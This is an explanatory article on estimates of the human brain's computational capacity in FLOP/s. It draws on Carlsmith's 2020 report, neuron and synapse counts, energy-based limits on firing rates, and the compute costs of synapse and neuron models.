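# Estimates of the computational capacity of the human brain

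## The question and the vocabulary of brains and computers

The computational capacity of the human brain is the number of elementary operations per second that a computer would need in order to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure this number directly, so researchers infer it from the brain's anatomy, its energy use, or the performance of machines that do part of its work. One of the earliest estimates, by the mathematician John von Neumann, appeared in 1958. Dozens more have followed, most of them between 10^11 (a one followed by eleven zeros) and 10^21, and neuroscientists have not agreed on any of them.

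Forecasters of artificial intelligence and researchers who hope to simulate brains have most wanted an estimate of the brain's computational capacity. Forecasters have used such estimates to guess when hardware would stop being the obstacle to human-level machines, and the researchers need one to know how large a computer to request. The fullest survey of the evidence is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts, mostly neuroscientists.

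### What a machine would have to match

Carlsmith treats a cognitive task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, so a machine is judged only by its answers. One example is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to take no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, about as well as an average peer reviewer. A third is to get a perfect score, within six hours, on new problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Machines now do contest mathematics at about this level. Two Chinese companies' systems scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

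The question is what number of operations per second, F, would let a computer with the right software perform any task a human brain can. Because F must be enough for every such task, a computer's success at one of them settles little. F only has to cover what one ordinary brain can do, not every human talent at its peak at once. Healthy human brains differ in size by up to a factor of two, but this hardly matters because estimates of F differ by factors of thousands.

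The question leaves out whether a machine would be conscious or have any moral standing, which would remain uncertain even if it passed every such test. If a task needs a body as well as a brain, F covers only the brain's share. The question also assumes that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can perform these tasks. Most scientists accept this, though a minority, including the physicist Roger Penrose, do not.

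### How a neuron works

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon divides near its end, and each tip meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook on mathematical models of neurons by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, compares the axon to an output device. It calls the sending neuron presynaptic and the receiving neuron postsynaptic.

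A neuron's signals depend on electricity. Pumps in the cell membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms, mainly sodium, potassium and chloride) different on its two sides. This difference produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that open to let particular ions through. This flow of ions changes the voltage.

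Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses open some of these channels. Excitatory inputs push the membrane potential towards a threshold, and inhibitory inputs hold it back. If the potential reaches the threshold, more channels open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the tips, where it opens channels that admit calcium. The calcium can cause small sacs inside the tip to merge with the membrane and release molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across the narrow gap at the synapse and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which opens channels there and changes that cell's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and many estimates of brain computation start by counting these events.

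Synapses differ in strength, which modellers represent with a single number for each synapse, the synaptic weight. The weight is the expected effect of an arriving spike on the receiving cell's voltage. It is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Weights change with the recent activity of the sending and receiving cells, among other factors. Neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity, and much of what a brain learns probably depends on them.

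The simplest useful model of all this, which the textbook presents under the heading *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, adds up the effects of all inputs to get a voltage u, and the neuron fires when u reaches a critical value ϑ from below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resting voltage is 0, that ϑ is 20, and that each excitatory event adds 1. Twenty such events close together make the cell fire, but it takes twenty-three if an inhibitory synapse with a weight of −3 is active at the same moment.

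In a model this simple, a synaptic event takes about one addition to simulate, which is why some estimates of brain computation are fairly low. But the model leaves out a lot, including chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, direct electrical connections between cells, possible contributions from glia (the brain cells that are not neurons), and any computation inside the dendrites. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this a computer would have to reproduce.

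### Counting operations

Computer engineers usually measure numerical work in floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, as digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

The two units are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. FLOP is an amount, like litres of water, while FLOP/s is a rate, like litres per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national computing power, calls them a stock and a flow and gives the conversion. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day.

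The prefixes for numbers this large are tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s is two orders of magnitude above one of 10^15 FLOP/s, or a hundred times as large.

FLOPs also differ in precision, because a computer can store each number with more or fewer binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers. AI systems can work with much less precise numbers, and a chip can process far more of these per second.

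The Rubin GPU shows how much this matters. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many arithmetic steps in parallel, and most advanced AI systems run on GPUs. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that its first systems built around Rubin had shipped. The table compares the peak speeds NVIDIA lists for one Rubin chip with the measured speed of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranks first on the twice-yearly TOP500 list.

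| Machine | Bits per number | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 64 | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| One Rubin GPU | 32 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| One Rubin GPU | 16 | 4 × 10^15 |
| One Rubin GPU | 8 | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| One Rubin GPU | 4 | 3.5 × 10^16 |
| LineShine | 64 | 2.2 × 10^18 |

The same chip performs about a thousand times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones, which complicates any comparison with a brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, but the definition of a FLOP behind that figure doesn't specify the number of bits. A single Rubin chip reaches four times that figure with 16-bit numbers, but only a thirtieth of it with 64-bit numbers.

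LineShine entered the ranking at the top in June 2026 and kept first place in November, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported. It has nearly 14 million processor cores, and TOP500 (2026) lists its power draw as 42 megawatts. Its score comes from a benchmark in which it solves a very large system of linear equations, which keeps the arithmetic units busy almost all the time. On a second benchmark, where the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its score on the first.

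FLOP/s describes only part of what a computer can do. A machine also has to store information and move it to the right place on time, and these tasks often limit brain simulation more than arithmetic does. Carlsmith isolates the arithmetic by assuming that memory and communication are adequate. Therefore, even if 10^15 FLOP/s is a correct estimate for the brain, a computer with that rating may not be able to do a brain's work.

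A brain does not perform floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that any figure in FLOP/s is a translation. The translation is difficult because neurons are noisy and the exact timing of their signals can matter. The question is still meaningful, just as one can ask how much arithmetic a computer needs to forecast the weather well, even though it does not reproduce the weather itself.

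### Hardware, software and training

A fast computer needs suitable software to do anything a brain does. Software here includes trained models as well as programs written by hand. Training a machine-learning system means running it on large numbers of examples or attempts and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Because training involves so many runs, it takes vastly more computation than using the system once afterwards. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training.

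Because training has an end, people measure it as a total in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). At its benchmark speed, LineShine would need about 53 days to do that many operations. One Rubin chip running continuously at its 16-bit peak would need about 80 years.

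Estimates of the brain's capacity almost always concern the speed needed to run a finished system, and leave out the resources needed to produce it. The same distinction applies to brain emulation, which aims to copy a nervous system in software. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that fitting a model to experimental data can take a great deal of computation, but it estimates only the hardware needed to run the model. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore exist for years before anyone knew how to train such a system or could afford to.

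Better software can also make up for slower hardware. Carlsmith points to a framework from the research group AI Impacts that plots this trade-off as curves, each showing the combinations of hardware and software that give the same performance. The most efficient software for a task need not work the way the brain does.

### Enough, and the least that would do

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can and cannot learn from the brain. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only existing bridge of this kind has 100,000 bricks. This shows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, since a cleverer design might need half as many.

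If a computer model that runs at F operations per second could reproduce everything a brain does, then the minimum computation needed to do the same things is F or less. The minimum could be far lower, because evolution shaped the brain under constraints that engineers do not share, such as the size of the skull and the impossibility of starting from scratch. However, the computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources in a nearly optimal way. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but if it is right, the brain's capacity would also be evidence about the minimum.

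An estimate of a sufficient F can still be too low if the model leaves out a process that the brain's performance depends on, just as a count of the bricks needed for a house is too low if it leaves out the foundations.

The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain has no single meaning, just as there is no single meaning for the number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge. You can still ask how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic.

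### Four ways to get a number

Carlsmith groups the attempts by four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts with the computation used by a machine that does the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit on its computation. The communication method infers the brain's computation from how much information it moves between its parts.

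Estimates of the brain's computational capacity differ by many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives estimates starting at 10^12 operations per second and an energy-based upper limit of about 7 × 10^21.

Better measurements would narrow this gap, but the instruments do not exist yet. As of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody could record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all, so nobody could say with confidence which simplified model of a neuron was good enough. Neuroscientists also did not know what task most brain circuits perform, which makes it hard to say what a model of a circuit can leave out. Without this evidence, experts rely on different starting assumptions. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others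 start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and want proof before they drop any of it. The evidence is seldom strong enough to change either group's view, so an expert's estimate often depends heavily on their starting assumptions.

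## How many neurons and synapses there are, and how often they fire

Researchers often start by calculating the number of synaptic events per second in the brain, even when they disagree about how detailed a brain model must be. They multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that arrive at each synapse per second. If they have no direct count of synapses, they estimate it by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Neuroscientists have counted neurons fairly well and synapses less well, and they know little about how often an average neuron fires.

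### Neurons

Published estimates of the number of neurons in a human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. By about 1991 most authors had settled on 100 billion, although Goriely points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that this figure has no clear source.

Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so estimates based on a few slices under a microscope can be misleading. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method called the isotropic fractionator, which avoids this problem. A researcher cuts the brain into regions and dissolves each one in detergent, which breaks the cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a small sample represents the whole region. A dye that binds to DNA makes every nucleus visible, and an antibody marks those that contain NeuN,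 a protein found in most types of neuron. Since each cell has one nucleus, counting the nuclei in the sample and scaling up gives the number of cells in the region.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied this method to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Only 19% of the neurons, about 16 billion, were in the cerebral cortex, although it made up 82% of the brain's mass. Nearly all the others, roughly 69 billion, were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most of these are granule cells, tiny neurons that each get excitatory input from only about four fibres.

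The 8.1 billion measures how much the four brains differed from one another. Goriely shows that the uncertainty about the average for men in general is larger. Dividing 8.1 billion by 2, the square root of the sample size, gives a standard error of about 4 billion. With only four brains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from 73 to 99 billion.

Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of only 67 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509, but weight did not predict neuron count among the five. The second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. Age does not obviously explain the difference either, because healthy people seem to lose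 very few cortical neurons as they get older.

Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death. That difficulty may justify a sample of only four brains, but so small a sample still limits what we can conclude.

Stereology, in which researchers count cells at regularly spaced points in intact slices, provides an independent check. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports counts from four Danish brains and concludes that the dissolving method can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly. The stain can miss some neurons, because some types do not contain NeuN. Estimates for the cortex alone vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21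 billion neurons, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

The human brain has at most about one glial cell for every neuron. Azevedo and colleagues found 84.6 billion cells that were not neurons, a count that includes the cells of blood vessels as well as glia. This corrected the common belief that glia outnumber neurons ten to one, which Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes in *The Human Brain in Numbers*. The ratio is higher in the cortex. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) identified more than 13,000 cells one by one in tissue from three people and found 1.5 glia for every neuron.

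### Synapses

A synapse is only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to count them. They count synapses in tiny samples and multiply the density by the volume of the whole tissue. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives typical figures for the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. It has an area of 190,000 square millimetres and is 2.5 millimetres thick, which gives a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres. At 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, it would contain about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, or 17,500 per neuron at the neuron density Lennie assumes.

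Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells with very few inputs, so multiplying 17,500 synapses by all 86 billion neurons, which gives 1.5 × 10^15, would overestimate the total. According to Carlsmith, most estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain.

Synapses start to decay soon after death, and human brains usually reach a laboratory hours or days later. Nuclei seem to survive the delay better. When Plaza-Alonso and colleagues left mouse brains for five hours before preserving them, the proportion of cells they identified as neurons did not change. Some synaptic structure survives too. *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex* presents reconstructions of 50 synapses from a person who had no brain disorder, and their parts are arranged much as they are in laboratory animals. The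 reconstructions don't show how many synapses had already decayed.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team quickly preserved the fresh tissue, cut it into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope and used machine learning to trace the cells. The software found 150 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. When people checked a selection by hand, they found that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. After correcting for these errors, the team estimated a total of about 153 million.

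The sample had about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre, roughly a fifth of the density Lennie used. At that density, the whole neocortex would have 7 × 10^13 synapses. But neurons in the sample were also about a third less dense than earlier studies of the same part of the cortex had suggested. There were about 9,500 synapses per neuron, which would give 1.5 × 10^14 synapses for 16 billion cortical neurons. The estimate therefore roughly doubles if you scale by the number of neurons instead of by volume.

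The sample came from one region of one patient's brain. It also included some white matter, the tissue below the cortex, which lowers the average synapse density because white matter is mostly axons and has few synapses. The tissue looked normal under an ordinary microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of epilepsy or of the drugs used to treat it. Still, none of these totals for the cortex comes close to 10^15.

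The reconstruction also shows how many synapses connect each pair of cells. In the automatic tracing, 96.5% of connections had a single synapse. But the software often breaks axons into pieces, which hides repeated contacts. When the team corrected one axon by hand, only 72% of its connections had a single synapse, and the axon made 53 synapses onto one neighbouring cell. A model that does one calculation for each connected pair of neurons would therefore need fewer calculations than one that treats every synapse separately.

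The human sample was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many of its cells were incomplete. The MICrONS project has reconstructed a thicker block of mouse visual cortex, measuring 0.87 by 1.3 by 0.82 millimetres. According to *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, the larger of the block's two parts is big enough to hold all the dendrites of a typical cortical neuron. Researchers can therefore count the inputs to individual cells instead of relying on an average. Mouse densities are a poor guide to human ones, though. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found nearly ten times fewer neurons per cubic millimetre in the human sample than other teams have found in mouse association cortex.

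### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Nobody can record from every neuron in a brain, so Lennie estimated the average firing rate from the brain's energy supply. Every spike lets ions cross the membrane, and the pumps that move them back run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. If we know how much ATP is available to the cortex and how much each spike uses, we can work out how many spikes that supply can support.

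Lennie estimated the energy used per spike by scaling up an existing energy budget for rat neurons, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. The result was 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP for each spike in a human cortical neuron. About half of this energy goes to the effects of the spike on the cells that receive it, and a third to sending it along the axon.

According to brain scans, the human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP. For 475 grams of cortex, this makes 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. Ion pumps use about half, or 1.7 × 10^21. Of that, neurons and glia need 1.3 × 10^21 just to maintain their resting voltages, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.

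Lennie divided this by 60 seconds, by 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons, and by the 2.2 × 10^9 molecules that the pumps use for each spike:

3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

An average cortical neuron would therefore fire about once every six seconds. AI Impacts did the same calculation and got the same answer. The inputs are uncertain, and Lennie tested how changing them affects the result.

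| Change to Lennie's assumptions | Average rate (Hz) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Ion pumps use 40% of the energy instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Ion pumps use 60% of the energy | 0.30 |
| The cortex uses 0.60 micromoles of glucose instead of 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Synapses fail to transmit 20% of spikes instead of 50% | 0.12 |
| Synapses fail to transmit 80% of spikes | 0.24 |
| The cortex has half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
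| Axons and dendrites are 25% thicker | 0.26 |

The estimated firing rates range from 0.02 to 0.51 Hz, a factor of 25, which makes it hard to accept Lennie's conclusion that no single source of error has a large effect. The range is wide because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps get only 40% of the cortex's energy, maintaining the resting voltages uses nearly all of that share.

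Lennie also combined five assumptions that each allow more spikes: less reliable synapses, insulation on a quarter of the axons, thicker branches, more glucose, and a larger share of energy for the pumps. Together they gave a rate of 0.94 Hz. Carlsmith treats this as an overestimate, which is reasonable for the combination, although it used a glucose figure of 0.50 micromoles and the highest published value was 0.60.

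The energy argument is more convincing as an upper limit on the average firing rate. By Lennie's best estimate, an average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses. Even with the five generous assumptions, the cortex would need more than the whole brain's normal energy supply at 3.1 Hz. An average of 100 Hz, which some estimates of brain computation have assumed, would require 79 times the energy the cortex normally uses.

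Individual neurons can still fire fast if most of the others stay quiet. Lennie counted ten spikes in a fifth of a second as a strong signal. If cortical neurons averaged 0.16 Hz, only one in 312 could send such a signal at any time. Busy regions can support more of these signals because increased blood flow brings them more fuel. The visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person watches a flickering pattern than in darkness, which would allow about one neuron in 63 to signal strongly if none of them fired at rest.

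### What electrodes record

Recordings often show much higher rates. Neurons in monkeys performing a task can fire 100 times a second for short periods. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* puts the baseline rate of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, at about 25 Hz in the auditory cortex. If every cortical neuron fired at that rate, the cortex's energy needs alone would exceed Lennie's figure for the whole body.

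Much of the gap probably comes from how researchers choose cells. Electrodes detect neurons by their spikes, so researchers are more likely to find cells that fire often, and large cells are easier to detect than small ones. Neurons that hardly ever fire may not appear in the data. Carlsmith cites a 2005 paper by Shoham and colleagues, who discuss an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense. The problem affects some cell types less than others, since inhibitory neurons and the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum tend to be active.

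There are also many slow-firing neurons and only a few fast ones, so missing the slow ones raises the measured average a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 neurons 90 fire at 0.05 Hz, nine at 1 Hz and one at 20 Hz. The true average is about 0.3 Hz. A researcher who finds only the ten most active neurons will report 2.9 Hz, nearly nine times the true average.

Methods that select cells regardless of how active they are give lower rates. Carlsmith puts average rates in living brains between 0.01 and 10 Hz, but much of this evidence comes from rats, whose cortex uses glucose about three times as fast per gram as human cortex. Lennie estimates that a human spike also takes about three times as much energy as a rat's, so human neurons probably fire less often.

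The experts Carlsmith consulted generally used average firing rates of 1 to 10 Hz. Carlsmith gives more weight to the energy evidence and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. This seems sensible for the cortex, but Lennie's calculation does not cover the cerebellum, where most neurons are, so applying a cortical rate to every synapse in the brain is a guess.

### Which number matters most

The table shows the range of plausible values. For firing rates, it runs from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top of the range the experts used.

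| Quantity | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 61 to 99 billion | 1.6 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 to 10 Hz | 100 |

The firing rate is the largest source of uncertainty, and the dispute over the figure of 86 billion neurons hardly affects the estimate. If we accept Carlsmith's narrower range for the firing rate, the firing rate and the number of synapses each add a factor of ten in uncertainty. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.

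Multiplying the extreme estimates of synapse count and firing rate probably overstates the uncertainty, because a neuron with more synapses uses more energy on each spike and so cannot fire as often on the same amount of energy. Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy supply might rule out some combinations of high synapse counts and high firing rates.

If each cortical neuron in Lennie's energy budget had 9,500 synapses, as the tissue from the epilepsy patient suggests, instead of 17,500, and everything else stayed the same, the pumps would use about 1.65 × 10^9 molecules of ATP per spike instead of 2.2 × 10^9. The firing rate that the energy supply could sustain would then rise from 0.16 to 0.21 Hz. As a result, the number of synaptic events per neuron would fall by only 28%, from about 2,800 to 2,000 per second, even though the number of synapses would fall by 46%.

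## Estimates from counting signals at synapses

If a computer needs a fixed number of operations to simulate a synaptic event, multiplying that number by the brain's synaptic events per second gives the cost of simulating its synapses. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per event. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the lowest and highest results are:

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

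10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The computation needed per synaptic event accounts for a factor of 100 in this range, as much as the synapse count and the firing rate combined. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on how much of a synapse's chemistry a computer model can safely omit.

Carlsmith argues that a model of the brain can ignore most of what happens inside a cell if it reproduces the signals the cell sends to other cells, because the cell's internal processes can affect the brain's performance only through those signals. Besides transmission at synapses, the model has to include when each neuron fires and how experience changes the network. It may also need other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, but Carlsmith guesses that these add little to the total computation.

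### The cost of one synaptic event

In the simplest model, a computer adds the synaptic weight to a running total whenever a spike arrives, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this.

Artificial neural networks use two operations for each connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their inputs vary in strength. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program can skip the multiplication and simply add the connection's weight when a spike arrives. Some researchers compare an artificial unit's input to a firing rate instead. One multiplication and one addition would then cover several spikes, so each spike would take less than two FLOP. But this saves computation only if neurons fire often relative to how often the network updates. A network that updates every connection ten times a second uses 20 FLOP per connection per second, while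 a synapse that receives one spike per second requires 1 FLOP per second in the simple model.

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar charges 50 FLOP per event in the 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*. Of these, 40 are for the shape of the response. When neurotransmitter opens the channels at a synapse, the current rises and then dies away as the channels close, so two spikes that arrive close together add up more than two that arrive far apart. Sarpeshkar treats this as a filter whose response lasts 20 milliseconds, which works out at two operations per millisecond. The other 10 FLOP are for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 Hz, the total is:

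2.4 × 10^14 × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Sarpeshkar presents this as a lower bound, but it assumes a rate of 5 Hz, which is above the energy limit of 3.1 Hz. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes even that limit as probably optimistic. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16.

The 40 FLOP may also be more than a computer needs. If many synapses on a neuron have responses of the same shape, and the responses add up, a program can add the weights of the arriving spikes first and apply the shape once for the whole neuron. At two operations per neuron per millisecond, this would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, compared with 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s if the program computes each response separately. The shortcut works less well if responses interact inside the dendrites. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the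 shape easily or leave it out, although one of them, Adam Marblestone, also stressed that spikes have to coincide and add up properly.

In a later chapter in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, Sarpeshkar (2012) estimates that the brain uses about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per floating-point operation. At 6 × 10^16 operations per second, the brain would use 12 watts, which is realistic. This is probably not independent support for that rate, since such efficiency figures are usually calculated by dividing the brain's power by an estimate of its operations per second.

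Synapses are also unreliable. When a spike arrives, each release site has some probability of releasing its neurotransmitter, from less than 0.1 at some synapses to more than 0.9 at others. To imitate one site, a computer can draw a random number and add the weight only if the number is lower than the probability. For a synapse with several sites, the number of releases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that sampling from an approximation of this distribution would take little computation.

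Many network models leave out the randomness and use a synapse's average effect. The brain can make a synapse reliable by giving it more release sites, so leaving others unreliable may just save resources. But the computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

Carlsmith chose 100 FLOP as the upper end to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 and leave a margin for anything else, rather than deriving it from a model of a synapse.

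### The cost of deciding when neurons fire

Deciding when neurons fire can take as much computation as processing signals at synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. In this method, the computer works on a synapse only when a spike arrives. But a neuron might fire at any moment, so most models recalculate its state a thousand or more times a second. Barak Pearlmutter, another of Carlsmith's experts, expected the computation for firing decisions to be negligible because synapses so outnumber neurons.

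The number of operations depends on the model. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the simple threshold unit used in many artificial networks, outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. This takes about one operation.

Eugene Izhikevich's model can imitate many of the firing patterns of real neurons with two equations:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

v is the membrane potential in millivolts, I is the input current, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The marks on the left-hand sides mean rates of change per millisecond. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. Under a constant input, the model can fire steadily, in bursts, or more and more slowly, depending on the values of a, b, c and d.

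The Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates a neuron's ion channels. One equation describes the voltage, and three more describe how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened or closed. These equations contain exponentials, which each take several operations to compute, and the model needs shorter time steps than simpler neuron models do.

| Model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
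|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^17 |

The compute figures for the two biological models come from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not verify them. The simplest integrate-and-fire model needs the least compute in that comparison, about 5 FLOP per millisecond, but Izhikevich reported that it cannot reproduce some basic behaviour of cortical neurons, such as firing more slowly as an input continues.

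Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models have predicted the behavior of real neurons fairly well. In a review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, and 60% to 100% of those of one type of inhibitory neuron. However, the experimenters injected current into the cell bodies of neurons outside a living brain, so the tests didn't measure how dendrites process incoming signals.

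In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Networks of simulated Hodgkin–Huxley-type neurons reproduce these rhythms well. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, very different settings gave nearly the same rhythm, so a model may not need to copy each neuron exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models cannot reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

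The estimate also depends on the length of the time step. Some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks needed steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. At 5 FLOP per step, simulating 10^11 such neurons would take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. Other networks of simple neurons recognise digits with steps of 1 millisecond.

A computer might also skip most of the steps. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating all the resulting spikes at once. Sarpeshkar counts computation only when a neuron fires, using 1,200 FLOP per spike, which is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, 10^11 neurons would need 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than running the model continuously would require.

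### The cost of learning

F has to include the computation needed for learning, because brains can learn new tasks. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith considers how much computation the proposed learning rules would require.

Hebbian rules change a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. A simple version is:

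change in weight = learning rate × sending activity × receiving activity × reward

This takes three multiplications, plus one addition to update the weight. Carlsmith estimates that rules of this kind take 3 to 5 FLOP per update.

Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, runs a network forwards to get an answer, works backwards through it to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Carlsmith assumes that the forward and backward passes take about the same amount of computation, so learning doubles the computation needed to run the network. Engineers usually count the backward pass as twice the forward one, which would triple it. Neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain could do anything like this, but several of Carlsmith's experts used gradient descent as a guide to how much computation the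 brain's learning probably takes.

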